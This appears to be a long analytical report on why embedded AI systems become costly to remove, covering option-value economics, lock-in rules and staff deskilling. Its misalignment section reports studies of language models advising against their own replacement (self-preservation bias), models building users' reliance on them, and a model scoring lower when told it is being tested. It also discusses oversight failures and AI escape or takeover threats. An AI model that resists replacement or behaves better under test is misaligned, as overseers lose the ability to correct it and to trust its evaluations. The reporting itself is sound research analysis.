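The model so far assumes that an owner must remove a system now or never, but the owner can also wait for better evidence. Economists have shown that waiting has value when a decision is expensive to undo. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck wrote the standard textbook treatment of this theory in 1994.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the value of delaying an irreversible investment with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now is worth $300 on average, after subtracting the cost. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, because the firm avoids a loss if the price falls.

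When a project's value V keeps changing unpredictably, a firm should invest only once V reaches

V* = I × β / (β − 1)

where I is the cost of the investment and

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the interest rate, σ measures how much the project's value varies from year to year, and δ is the annual cost of delay as a share of that value. In the standard case, r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, which gives β = 2 and V* = 2I, so the firm should wait until the benefit is twice the cost. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) had found that reasonable assumptions are enough to produce a threshold this high. If σ rises to 30%, the required benefit rises to about 2.8 times the cost. If σ stays at 20% and δ doubles to 8%, the required benefit falls to about 1.4 times the cost.

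The benefit of removing an AI is the expected harm avoided, which changes as evidence arrives. After two years of AI use, removal would cost the office $196 million, so it would be worth the cost if the chance of a $10 billion disaster were 2%. But under the standard rule, the office should wait until the chance reaches about 3.9%. A careful owner could therefore keep a system whose expected harm already exceeds the cost of removing it.

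But the standard case assumes that the cost of removal stays the same during the wait, and it may rise. Suppose an office has used AI for one year, and tests next year will show that the chance of disaster is either 4% or zero, which are equally likely. Removing the AI now costs $43 million. If that cost stayed the same, waiting would cost about $21 million on average, because there is a 50% chance that the office would not need to remove the AI. But the cost will have risen to $196 million by then, so waiting costs $98 million on average. Ignoring interest, profits from the AI and any disaster in the meantime, waiting for this test is cheaper only if the cost of removal less than doubles over the year.

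### When the harm is permanent

Waiting is also less attractive if the harm it allows is permanent. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes two kinds of irreversibility. Money spent on preventing pollution is hard to recover, which favours waiting, but the pollution may be impossible to undo, which favours acting early.

In his example, a policy that ends a source of pollution costs $2 billion and prevents $2.5 billion of damage on average, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now. Society could instead wait ten years to learn whether each ton does $10 or $30 of damage a year. If 2% of the pollution disappears naturally each year, acting now gains $1.24 billion over waiting but gives up flexibility worth $1.33 billion, so waiting is slightly better. If only 1% disappears each year, the gain rises to $1.49 billion and society should act now.

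Greater uncertainty makes waiting the better choice again, even at the slower rate of decay, if the damage per ton could be either nothing or $40. The average damage has not changed, but society would more strongly regret spending the $2 billion if the pollution proved harmless. According to Sims in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, the effect of unrecoverable spending is often the larger of the two effects.

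An office with AI has to weigh that spending against two permanent losses, the disaster itself and the departure of experienced staff, who leave whether or not the AI ever does any harm. Removing the AI is also easier to reverse than building a factory. If the fear proved unfounded, the office could switch the AI back on, losing mainly what it spent on the disruption and training. The case for waiting is therefore weaker for AI than for most investments, at least in organisations whose fallback capacity is shrinking quickly.

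### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the same problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its consequences to see why they should. He adds that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

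Suppose evidence shows that the office's AI has a 4% chance of causing the $10 billion disaster, an expected harm of $400 million. Removing the AI costs $43 million after one year, $196 million after two, and $604 million after three. If the evidence arrives after three years, the office therefore keeps a system that it would have removed a year earlier on the same evidence.

Collingridge judged decisions partly by how long a mistake takes to correct and how much the correction costs. The model represents these as G/R, the years needed to close the gap, and C, the cost of removal. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners who fear a shortage expect demand to grow and build enough capacity to meet it. Consumers then use the extra supply, which seems to confirm the forecast. An office that buys enough AI to handle 20% growth may likewise find enough new work to fill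 that capacity, so planning for growth could help cause the growth that makes removal expensive.

Opposition to removal also grows. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the loss of control to groups that form around a technology and benefit from its survival. Sourbut similarly expects people whose livelihoods depend on an AI to resist unplugging it.

The dilemma describes a tendency that does not always hold. Genus and Stirling report that some critics think Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society, when the two develop together. Collingridge himself thought people could keep some control by choosing flexible technologies and keeping several options open. Early ignorance about AI is also only partial, since researchers have discussed its dangers for decades. But an office cannot learn from general warnings whether its own claims system has a 0.4% or a 6% chance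 of causing a disaster, and its decision depends on that difference.

### How fast adoption is moving

In September 2023, 3.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. By late 2025, about 10% did (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function. By that broader measure, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). If it kept rising at that pace, half of American businesses would be using AI by late 2029. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 41% already use it, according to Willison's calculation from the bureau's data (2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

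Few businesses report that AI has changed their staffing. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.0% of businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 95.7% saw no change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In that survey, 69% of firms used AI, a much higher share than in the Census data, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

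Those expectations imply a tiny gap: an office of 1,000 would have 993 people for 1,008 people's work, and with the same training capacity its backlog would be about a quarter of one staff-year. Averages obscure the firms that change fastest, such as Travelers in its claims call centres. Headcounts also don't measure whether people could still do the work unaided, and studies of deskilling have mixed results. Still, the typical firm in early 2026 was far from the position of the imaginary office.

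Delegation to AI agents is harder to measure because none of these surveys tracks what share of decisions takes effect before a person sees them. About two-thirds of American firms that use AI mainly use it to help people with their tasks, according to The Culled Criterion's summary of Census research, *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. Individual companies have handed over much more. Airbnb's AI assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Replacing it with people would take about 1,670 eight-hour shifts a day if each interaction took ten minutes, or about 330 if each took two.

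COBOL systems took much longer to become hard to replace, largely because the people who understood them left gradually, as they retired. If careers last 40 years and ages are evenly spread, an employer that stops hiring loses a fortieth of its original staff each year, so it takes 32 years to go from 1,000 people to 200, compared with three years in the imaginary office. An employer that used AI only to avoid replacing people who retire would be closer to the COBOL timetable, although growth in its work could still make removal expensive sooner.

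### The warning about Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The foreword compares these models with Huawei and ZTE equipment, and warns that removing deeply embedded foreign technology takes years and costs taxpayers billions of dollars. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported this warning as a forecast for the AI models themselves.

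But the figures of years and billions come from the record of telephone equipment. The foreword says that replacing products built on a Chinese model "can take months of work". That is consistent with the Pentagon's replacement of Claude, which took a little over seven months. AI is also making such migrations easier.

The committees' best argument for a longer estimate is that models already in use are hard to find. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy without learning where the model came from. According to the foreword, new licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which resembles the cheap first contract and expensive renewal in Farrell and Klemperer's pricing model. Both problems concern moving to another supplier's AI, so the warning provides little evidence about how long companies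 would take to do the work without any AI.

### Why there is no general date

Researchers know most about how quickly unused skills fade. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) calls this the best-measured part of its model and cites an analysis of 189 data points from 53 studies. The rate varies greatly between kinds of work. Park and colleagues fitted their model to four activities and reported a 25-fold range in the rate of forgetting, but that range compares a rate per study session with a rate per month. In the same units, their rate for doctors performing colonoscopies is more than 40 times their rate for airline pilots, and each rate comes from a single observed decline.

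Park and colleagues propose a general threshold, predicting that human skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert performance on the tasks in question. By their benchmark scores, GPT-4 passed that level in March 2023, yet most executives surveyed three years later saw no effect on productivity or employment. The threshold could still correctly predict where skills will eventually settle, but an organisation cannot use it to estimate how long it has before they collapse.

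The other quantities are even less certain. Few organisations have tested how many people they could train in a year if their AI were gone, or how much of the work left undone would matter. The surveys don't measure how much extra work firms have taken on only because AI made it cheap. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations often expect their old abilities to return on their own once a system is gone, so managers' estimates of recovery time may be too short. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a particular AI system will cause a disaster, which in the model determines whether a given price is prohibitive.

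Different reasonable assumptions about these quantities give very different dates. Suppose a second office also starts with 1,000 people and trains 400 a year, but keeps 900 of the original staff permanently and sees its work grow by only 5% a year. After three years, removing its AI would cost about $37 million, less than the first office would pay after one year. Its removal cost would take about 18 years to reach the $604 million that the first office faces after three.

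## What changes if the embedded AI is misaligned?

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, whether or not it is conscious or hostile. For example, an insurer's AI claims agents might have learned in training to win good ratings from customers and auditors rather than to settle claims correctly. The two aims could produce the same decisions for years.

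Misalignment changes how badly the insurer may need to remove the agents and how hard it is to reach that decision. The switching cost stays the same, because the insurer would be short of the same staff either way.

### How a misaligned AI differs from COBOL

COBOL programs have no aims. Their bugs serve no purpose, and the programs never advise their owners on whether to keep using them.

Faults in legacy systems are mostly visible. If a bank's overnight run fails, its balances are wrong in the morning. Some faults stay hidden for decades, but the IRS found several by comparing its new tax engine with the old one. A misaligned AI could pass every such comparison and still misbehave later. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that tests can miss behaviour that appears only under conditions the tests didn't cover, and that an AI may make too many decisions too quickly for people to inspect them.

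An insurer that stops using AI gives up speed and low costs that its rivals still have, whereas a bank that has paid to replace its COBOL system does not fall behind rivals that keep theirs.

### A visible cost and an uncertain danger

Sienicki and Sienicki write that people can be technically able to stop a system and still face strong practical pressure to keep it running. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, illustrates that pressure in its essay *Takeover Not Required* (2025). In its example, AI raises the number of lives a hospital saves from 100 a week to 200. Removing the AI would only return the hospital to what was recently normal, but people would see it as killing 100 patients a week.

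The hospital's reluctance could be reasonable. Removing the AI would cause about 5,200 more deaths a year. If removal also prevented a disaster that could kill a million people, the yearly chance of that disaster would have to be above 0.52% for removal to save lives on balance. Although the hospital can count its patients, nobody can tell it whether the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1% or 1%.

MIRI's essay argues that experts will always disagree about whether the next system is safe, while unplugging the current one becomes more disruptive with each generation. It therefore calls "We can just shut it down" a fabricated option, meaning one that sounds available but isn't viable. It gives an example from 1931, when the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes to honour Thomas Edison. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and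 endanger lives, and the government settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

The Edison case is weak evidence, as the essay partly concedes, because a tribute is a poor reason to risk lives. The federal government's old computers are a better example, since agencies keep running several of them despite known security weaknesses. Organisations clearly tolerate known risks when the remedy is expensive, but the claim that they would also tolerate a serious chance of catastrophe is conjecture.

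*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes a stronger claim, also a conjecture, that people would lose power to AI mainly through governments neglecting grave dangers that attract little attention. Its reason is that each decision made without people leaves institutions less able to judge the next one.

### The supplier's incentive to fix the problem

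A supplier could make its AI safer before any customer had to leave. But in Burnat and Davidson's model (*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, 2026), high switching costs weaken the supplier's incentive to do so.

In the model, a supplier decides how open to make its system to inspection (t) and how much to reduce its risk (e). The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system (m). The chance of harm is θ − e, where θ is the chance if the supplier does nothing. The chance that somebody obtains evidence a regulator can act on is

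p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

where α and β measure how much openness and monitoring contribute.

Monitoring benefits the customer only if the evidence gives it some recourse, such as compensation or a believable threat to leave. A switching cost of s cuts the value of that recourse from δ to δ/(1 + s). A customer that cannot easily leave therefore monitors less, which gives regulators less evidence. The supplier then expects fewer penalties and spends less on safety. It discloses only as much as customers' purchasing rules require. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the paperwork is in order but the risk remains too high.

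In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the supplier does nothing.

| Switching cost | Independent audits | Monitoring (m) | Risk reduction (e) | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (s = 9) | None | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Low (s = 1) | None | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Low (s = 1) | Strong | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

Lower switching costs remove about a quarter of the remaining harm. Strong audits that the supplier cannot obstruct remove all of it, and in this example they would do so even if switching costs were high. Lock-in makes the problem worse, but the lack of independent evidence matters more.

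Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data. They also assume that everyone knows the size of the risk. If an AI is misaligned, its developer may not know, and the threat of a penalty does little to make a company fix a fault it has not found.

### When every supplier's model has the same flaw

An insurer that distrusts its AI can replace it, as the Pentagon replaced Claude, but this helps only if the new model doesn't share the old one's flaw. Suppose the old model has a dangerous flaw. If 5% of models have such a flaw and flaws are independent, replacement removes 95% of the danger. If the new model has a 60% chance of sharing the flaw, replacement removes only 40%, and the insurer may have to consider removing the AI without replacing it, which is far more expensive.

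Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become clear. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. The paper suggests that overlapping training data and similar training methods may be responsible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Models' mistakes could therefore become more alike as the models improve.

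In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. They compressed answers from pairs of models, drawn from a set of 38, to measure how much structure the texts shared, then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, this agreement averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing an unusual model may therefore reduce shared errors, but it does not eliminate them.

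All three studies measured wrong answers, and models can share a misconception without sharing an aim. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest example of a shared disposition. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users' conversations with Sydney spread across the internet and into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But a model that can imitate Sydney on request does not necessarily have Sydney's aims, so it remains conjecture that several suppliers' models could share a hidden aim.

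### An AI's advice about its own replacement

Managers who rely on an AI for other decisions may also ask it whether they should replace it. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models test scores for a system in use and a slightly better candidate. Each model judged the same scores twice, once as the current system and once as the candidate. They counted a model's answers as biased if it recommended keeping the current system when it played that system, but replacing it when it played the candidate.

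Across 1,000 invented scenarios, 13 of the 23 models were biased more than 40% of the time. The rate was 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Biased models often cited switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned when they played the current system, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when they played the candidate replacement.

The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than two percentage points better, when an honest adviser might also prefer to keep the current system. Migliarini and colleagues therefore asked the models to judge as outsiders. Their verdicts as outsiders tended to match the ones they gave as the candidate, so most of the distortion came from playing the role of the current system. The bias also persisted in a version where the current system was known to write more malicious or vulnerable code. Six models tested on that version had bias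 rates from 31% to 78%.

A low rate does not prove good judgement. In a comparison based on real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any competitor, including weaker ones.

The scenarios were artificial, and the models may have been playing the parts they were given. Migliarini and colleagues say their measure does not reveal motives. An insurer would get the same bad advice whatever the motive, but nobody in the study was deciding whether to replace a working system. So it is still conjecture that an AI could raise switching costs through bad advice. Some models also tend to build their own provider's services into the code they write, which might raise switching costs without any advice.

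Reliance on an AI's advice can also build up over time. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can do nothing except advise a person. The share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, ε, changes each round:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is the share of reliance that fades each round, and η measures how strongly the AI's messages encourage reliance. If ε starts at 10%, η is 20% and δ is 5%, the person follows the advice 63% of the time after five rounds and about 80% of the time eventually. If the AI then stopped encouraging reliance, that share would take about 14 rounds to halve.

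Oberman proves that an AI rewarded for approval benefits from making people rely on it only if the relationship lasts long enough to repay the effort. In one example, the best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. A safety test with short sessions could therefore miss the problem. This is a mathematical result about an ideal strategy, and the model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans.

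### Losing ground to rivals

In an essay, MIRI imagines two investment firms with equally good AI. One has staff study every trade the AI recommends, and the other makes the trades immediately. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can trade far more often. Competition thus puts cautious firms at a disadvantage even before anyone considers removing the AI.

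Low switching costs could make this worse because, as the essay points out, organisations readily move to the best model they can afford. The most capable system, which would also be the most dangerous if misaligned, is then likely to be running much of the economy already.

An example shows why companies may not want to be the first to remove their AI. Two insurers each use an AI, and each AI raises both insurers' expected losses from a future disaster by $150 million apiece. Removing the AIs costs each insurer $200 million if they do it together. An insurer that removes its AI alone pays $500 million because it loses customers to its rival.

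| | Rival keeps its AI | Rival removes its AI |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer keeps its AI | $300m | $150m |
| Insurer removes its AI | $650m | $200m |

The table shows the insurer's total expected loss. Keeping the AI is cheaper whatever the rival does, so both companies keep it and lose $300 million each. If both removed it, each would lose only $200 million. A rule that bound both companies would solve the problem, unless a foreign competitor could take their customers.

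Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people lose the means to make them do so. Oil states are a partial precedent, since governments funded by oil revenue rather than taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

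Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, the economy and the state could still drift away from what people want, so aligning each AI with its owner would not be enough to prevent this. Remedies in one area can also cause problems in another. For example, if the state distributed the profits from AI, people would keep their incomes but would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

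Countries face the same pressure as the two insurers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, people could end up with the least influence in the most powerful economies. They therefore expect limits on AI to be mainly stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

Firms do compete to adopt AI, and the fall in hiring of junior claims adjusters resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop building skills they expect AI to replace. But most firms had seen no productivity gain from AI by early 2026, so the typical firm would have lost little by giving it up. There is no direct evidence that losing market share leads to a permanent loss of human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to reverse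 it.

### Why people might still be able to stop

In early 2020 governments closed schools, shops and borders within weeks and told billions of people to stay at home. Once people were visibly dying, governments accepted losses on a scale that most forecasters would probably have called politically impossible before the pandemic. People's willingness to accept losses to escape a danger can evidently grow very quickly, and their usable leverage over an AI can grow with it.

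In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts such as that of Kulveit and colleagues, in which every feedback loop makes matters worse and people hardly resist. Disruptive technology has provoked organised opposition before, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, demanding rules on AI. Today's opponents include highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

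But resistance does not always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and he expects workers and companies that depend on AI to form a powerful bloc to defend it. His argument makes it less likely that dependence on AI would grow unopposed, but it does not show which side would win.

People also have less disruptive options than switching everything off. If the hypothetical office that had used AI for three years took back only half of the work it lacked the staff to do, it would create only a quarter of the backlog that taking back all of it would. The office could start by taking back the decisions that could do the most damage and leave routine letters to the AI.

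It could also hand work back gradually, as new staff finished training. That would take 3.8 years but avoid the $584 million of undone work that an immediate shutdown would cause. In the meantime the AI would do half its former work on average, equivalent to running it fully for another 1.9 years. If a disaster would cost $10 billion, gradual removal is cheaper if the yearly chance of one is below about 3%.

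This calculation assumes that the danger falls in proportion to the AI's workload. That is plausible if the danger comes from ordinary errors, but less plausible if the AI is misaligned. A misaligned AI might do as much harm with a tenth of its former access, or act sooner because its owner had begun to withdraw it.

### How much warning people would need

People keep their leverage over an embedded AI if convincing evidence of misalignment arrives early enough for them to decide and act before irreversible harm occurs. In 2020, deciding and acting both took weeks. If the office needed six months to reach a decision, it would need more than four years' warning to remove its AI gradually. With less warning, it would have to shut the AI down suddenly and accept the consequences.

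Those who expect leverage to last must therefore show that clear evidence would come early enough. *People will try to make ASI*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, presents their argument as an objection to its own thesis: small catastrophes would come before large ones, the danger would become obvious years in advance, and people would then stop. The pandemic supports only the claim that people would stop once the danger was obvious. It was already killing people when governments acted, whereas a misaligned AI might do no visible harm until it was too late to stop it. The lockdowns were also meant to be temporary, and so many countries imposed them at once that few fell behind their rivals.

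Those who expect leverage to disappear must show either that the danger would stay hidden or disputed until it was too late, or that people would refuse to act even on clear proof. The pandemic lockdowns are evidence against the second possibility, so the argument depends mainly on the first. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that the public gets used to AIs' escape attempts as the attempts gradually become more competent, and that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that gave people time to respond. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* draws a gloomier lesson from the pandemic and predicts that misinformation and party politics would prevent agreement once AI became a political issue.

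Weaker or less careful systems could still provide warnings, and so could tests, if models behave the same way in tests as in deployment. In Migliarini and colleagues' study, telling one reasoning model that it was being evaluated cut its bias from 33% to 20%, but its scores varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance. If the drop is real, tests could make a model look safer than it is.

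Some safeguards need less warning because they act before people understand the problem or agree on its cause. Sienicki and Sienicki describe automatic limits that are triggered by a warning sign. For example, an insurer could stop payments automatically whenever the day's total rose 20% above usual. That would catch a sudden theft but miss an AI that overpaid by 2% every day, and it would not recover money already paid out.

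## What keeps the cost of leaving down?

An organisation that can stop using its AI system at little cost needs less warning of problems with it. Lawmakers have concentrated on measures that make it cheaper to change suppliers. Other measures preserve the ability to work without AI, but these usually cost more.

### A second supplier and a private set of tests

An organisation can most directly make a model easier to replace by keeping a second supplier whose model has already passed its checks. The State Department, whose chatbot already worked with several models, stopped using Claude far sooner than the Pentagon, which had relied on one model for classified work. The Pentagon's systems were also more complex and harder to certify, so the lack of a second supplier explains only part of the difference.

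Keeping a second supplier costs money every year, because the organisation has to test two models and may lose a discount for buying everything from one company. If an insurer spends $10 million a year on AI and its main supplier offers 10% off for exclusivity, keeping a second supplier costs $1 million a year before any testing. A second supplier also gives incomplete protection. Hopkins and colleagues observe that AI supply chains lack redundancy and that nearly all AI products depend on infrastructure companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Models from two different laboratories could therefore fail in the same cloud outage.

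The organisation also needs a way to tell whether the second model does the work properly. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) argues that buyers should keep control of their own test cases and marking method. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down on the same day. A company that used that Claude model and kept its tests on OpenAI's tools would have had to rebuild the tests and choose a new model in the same two months.

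Most of the cost of a test suite is experts' time. If experienced claims handlers spend half an hour agreeing on the right answer to each of 2,000 past claims, the suite takes 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year. Bun relied on tests of this kind to move quickly to a new programming language.

A written specification has a similar use. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes software development in which AI agents derive both the program and its tests from a specification. A company that owns the specification could ask another supplier's agents to rebuild the program. People who had to do the work by hand could use the same document, so a specification is one of the few measures that reduce both the cost of replacing the AI and the cost of removing it.

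### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers a right to move to another provider or to their own computers. A provider can demand no more than two months' notice, and the move must normally finish within a further 30 days, according to PYMNTS. The old provider must help with the migration and hand over the customer's data in a common, machine-readable format. Mondaq's *The EU Data Act* adds that providers may charge for switching until 12 January 2027, when a ban takes effect.

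Providers may still charge a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, which could cost far more than moving the data. Suppose an insurer has two years left on a contract worth €5 million a year, and moving its files costs €20,000. A penalty of 10% of the remaining payments would be €1 million.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of British cloud customers changed provider each year. Many of those who stayed were presumably content, but the CMA also blamed technical barriers and the fees for moving data out. TechRound reports that Google has gone further than the Act requires by dropping its charges when customers process data on two clouds in parallel, while Microsoft charges for transfers at cost. Amazon and Google already offered some free transfers to departing businesses that applied. Lower fees help, but customers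 still have to pay for rewriting software, which was also the main obstacle for Greenstein's mainframe buyers.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers AI. PYMNTS describes it as applying broadly to software that customers rent over the internet, which would include many AI services. But according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the definition is so unclear that many such services may fall outside it. It is also unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand its data. If the Act covers an AI supplier, the insurer would get its records back but would still have to adapt its prompts and test a new model.

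The EU is also considering amendments to its switching rules. The Council, which represents national governments, favours a version that would exempt contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025 from most of the rules if the provider has largely adapted the service to a single customer or is a small or medium-sized company. Neither exemption would apply to basic computing infrastructure, and the limits on switching charges would remain. The Council and the European Parliament held different positions in June 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), and the text could still change.

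### American purchasing rules

The US government has tried to limit lock-in through its own contracts. In memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told federal agencies to include protections against lock-in when they buy AI. These include portable data and models, rights to code written under the contract, clear pricing and a requirement that suppliers pass on their knowledge. When agencies run independent tests, they must use data that the supplier can't see, so it can't tune its model to the questions.

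M-25-22 covers new contracts and renewals from about the end of September 2025, and it appears to remain in force. A December 2025 memo added documentation requirements for suppliers and will expire after two years unless the budget office extends it, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. But M-25-22 exempts national security systems, so it did not protect the Pentagon from depending on Claude on its classified networks.

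The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, has since written more specific terms. Its AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and overrides conflicting terms in a supplier's agreements, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Before a supplier retires a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the successor alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. A month may be enough to adjust prompts, but it is too short if security approval takes six months. A supplier reselling another company's model only has to pass on the retirement notice within five business days and do its best to arrange early access.

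Agencies also need to retrieve their data before they leave. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a March draft of the clause, called for exports complete enough for another system to reconstruct the data and the links between records. Zava notes that the final version requires the supplier to delete the government's data, including embeddings and fine-tuned models, at the end of the contract unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that forgot to export this material first could find it harder to replace the system.

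*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause also allows the government to suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed performance problems. However, if the government ends a contract for cause, the final clause caps what the supplier must pay towards decommissioning at 25% of the order's value. If shutting down a system bought for $4 million cost $3 million, the agency could recover at most $1 million. The right to suspend gives the government more formal leverage, but the cap could make that leverage harder to use by leaving the government with more of the bill.

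M-25-22 comes closest to planning for removal by asking agencies to decide in advance, when practicable, what would make them stop using a system. Otherwise, the American and European rules mostly help customers replace one supplier with another. Exporting readable records would help an insurer's staff continue open claims by hand, but 60 handlers would still be too few for 3,000 claims a day. Portability could also make removal harder, because managers who know they can change suppliers have less reason to limit how much work they give to AI.

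### Practising without AI

Autopilots do much of the flying on airliners, but pilots still have to practise flying by hand in simulators. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested how well these skills last by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing when an instrument had failed.

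The study was small, but it suggests what a drill should cover. An insurer that had its staff fill in forms by hand for a day might wrongly conclude that they were ready to work without AI. A better drill would include disputed claims, missing documents and suspected fraud, where handlers have to decide what to investigate. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight also did worse on the mental tasks, so people may keep more of their skill if they supervise a system attentively.

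Hospitals have written procedures for working when their electronic records fail, but staff don't always manage to use them. *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen et al., 2018) examined 76 reports of safety incidents during such failures. In 46% of the reports, either the staff had not followed the procedures or there were none. Only about 28% indicated that staff had carried out the procedures successfully. Staff rarely file a report when everything goes well, so these figures exaggerate how often the procedures fail. They do show that written procedures are not enough if staff haven't practised using them.

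Practising work without AI is fairly cheap. If 200 employees each do it one day a month, the organisation gives up 2,400 working days a year. That is about 11 people's annual work, or roughly $900,000 if each person costs $80,000 a year.

An organisation can also limit how much it delegates, so that people practise as part of their normal work. The insurer whose AI settles 3,000 claims a day has about six people checking 5% of them. If people settled a randomly chosen fifth of the claims, the insurer would need 25 handlers, plus five people to check the AI's share. Random selection matters because staff who received only the claims the AI found difficult would have no easy ones for training beginners. The 24 extra people would cost about $1.9 million a year, or roughly $2.50 per claim across all claims, assuming 250 working days. In an emergency, the handlers could keep a fifth of the work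 going without delay.

### The price of idle capacity

Keeping enough people to take back most of the work is much more expensive. The hypothetical office that had used AI for three years had 200 people left to do the work of 1,728. It could train 400 recruits a year, and each staff-year of undone work cost it $200,000. The table compares ways of preparing for the sudden removal of the AI, assuming that a full-time instructor can train eight recruits a year. The last column shows how likely removal would have to be each year for each measure to pay for itself.

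| Measure | Yearly price | Reduction in removal cost | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 400 more staff | $32m | $266m | 12% |
| Keep 50 instructors, doubling training capacity | $4m | $292m | 1.4% |
| Do both | $36m | $425m | 8.5% |

On these assumptions, the office should give keeping instructors priority over keeping spare staff. Instructors would look less attractive if recruits needed close individual attention or if suitable recruits were scarce. Spare staff would look better if they did useful work in the meantime. If they spent half their time checking the AI or dealing with difficult customers, the break-even chance would fall from 12% to 6%.

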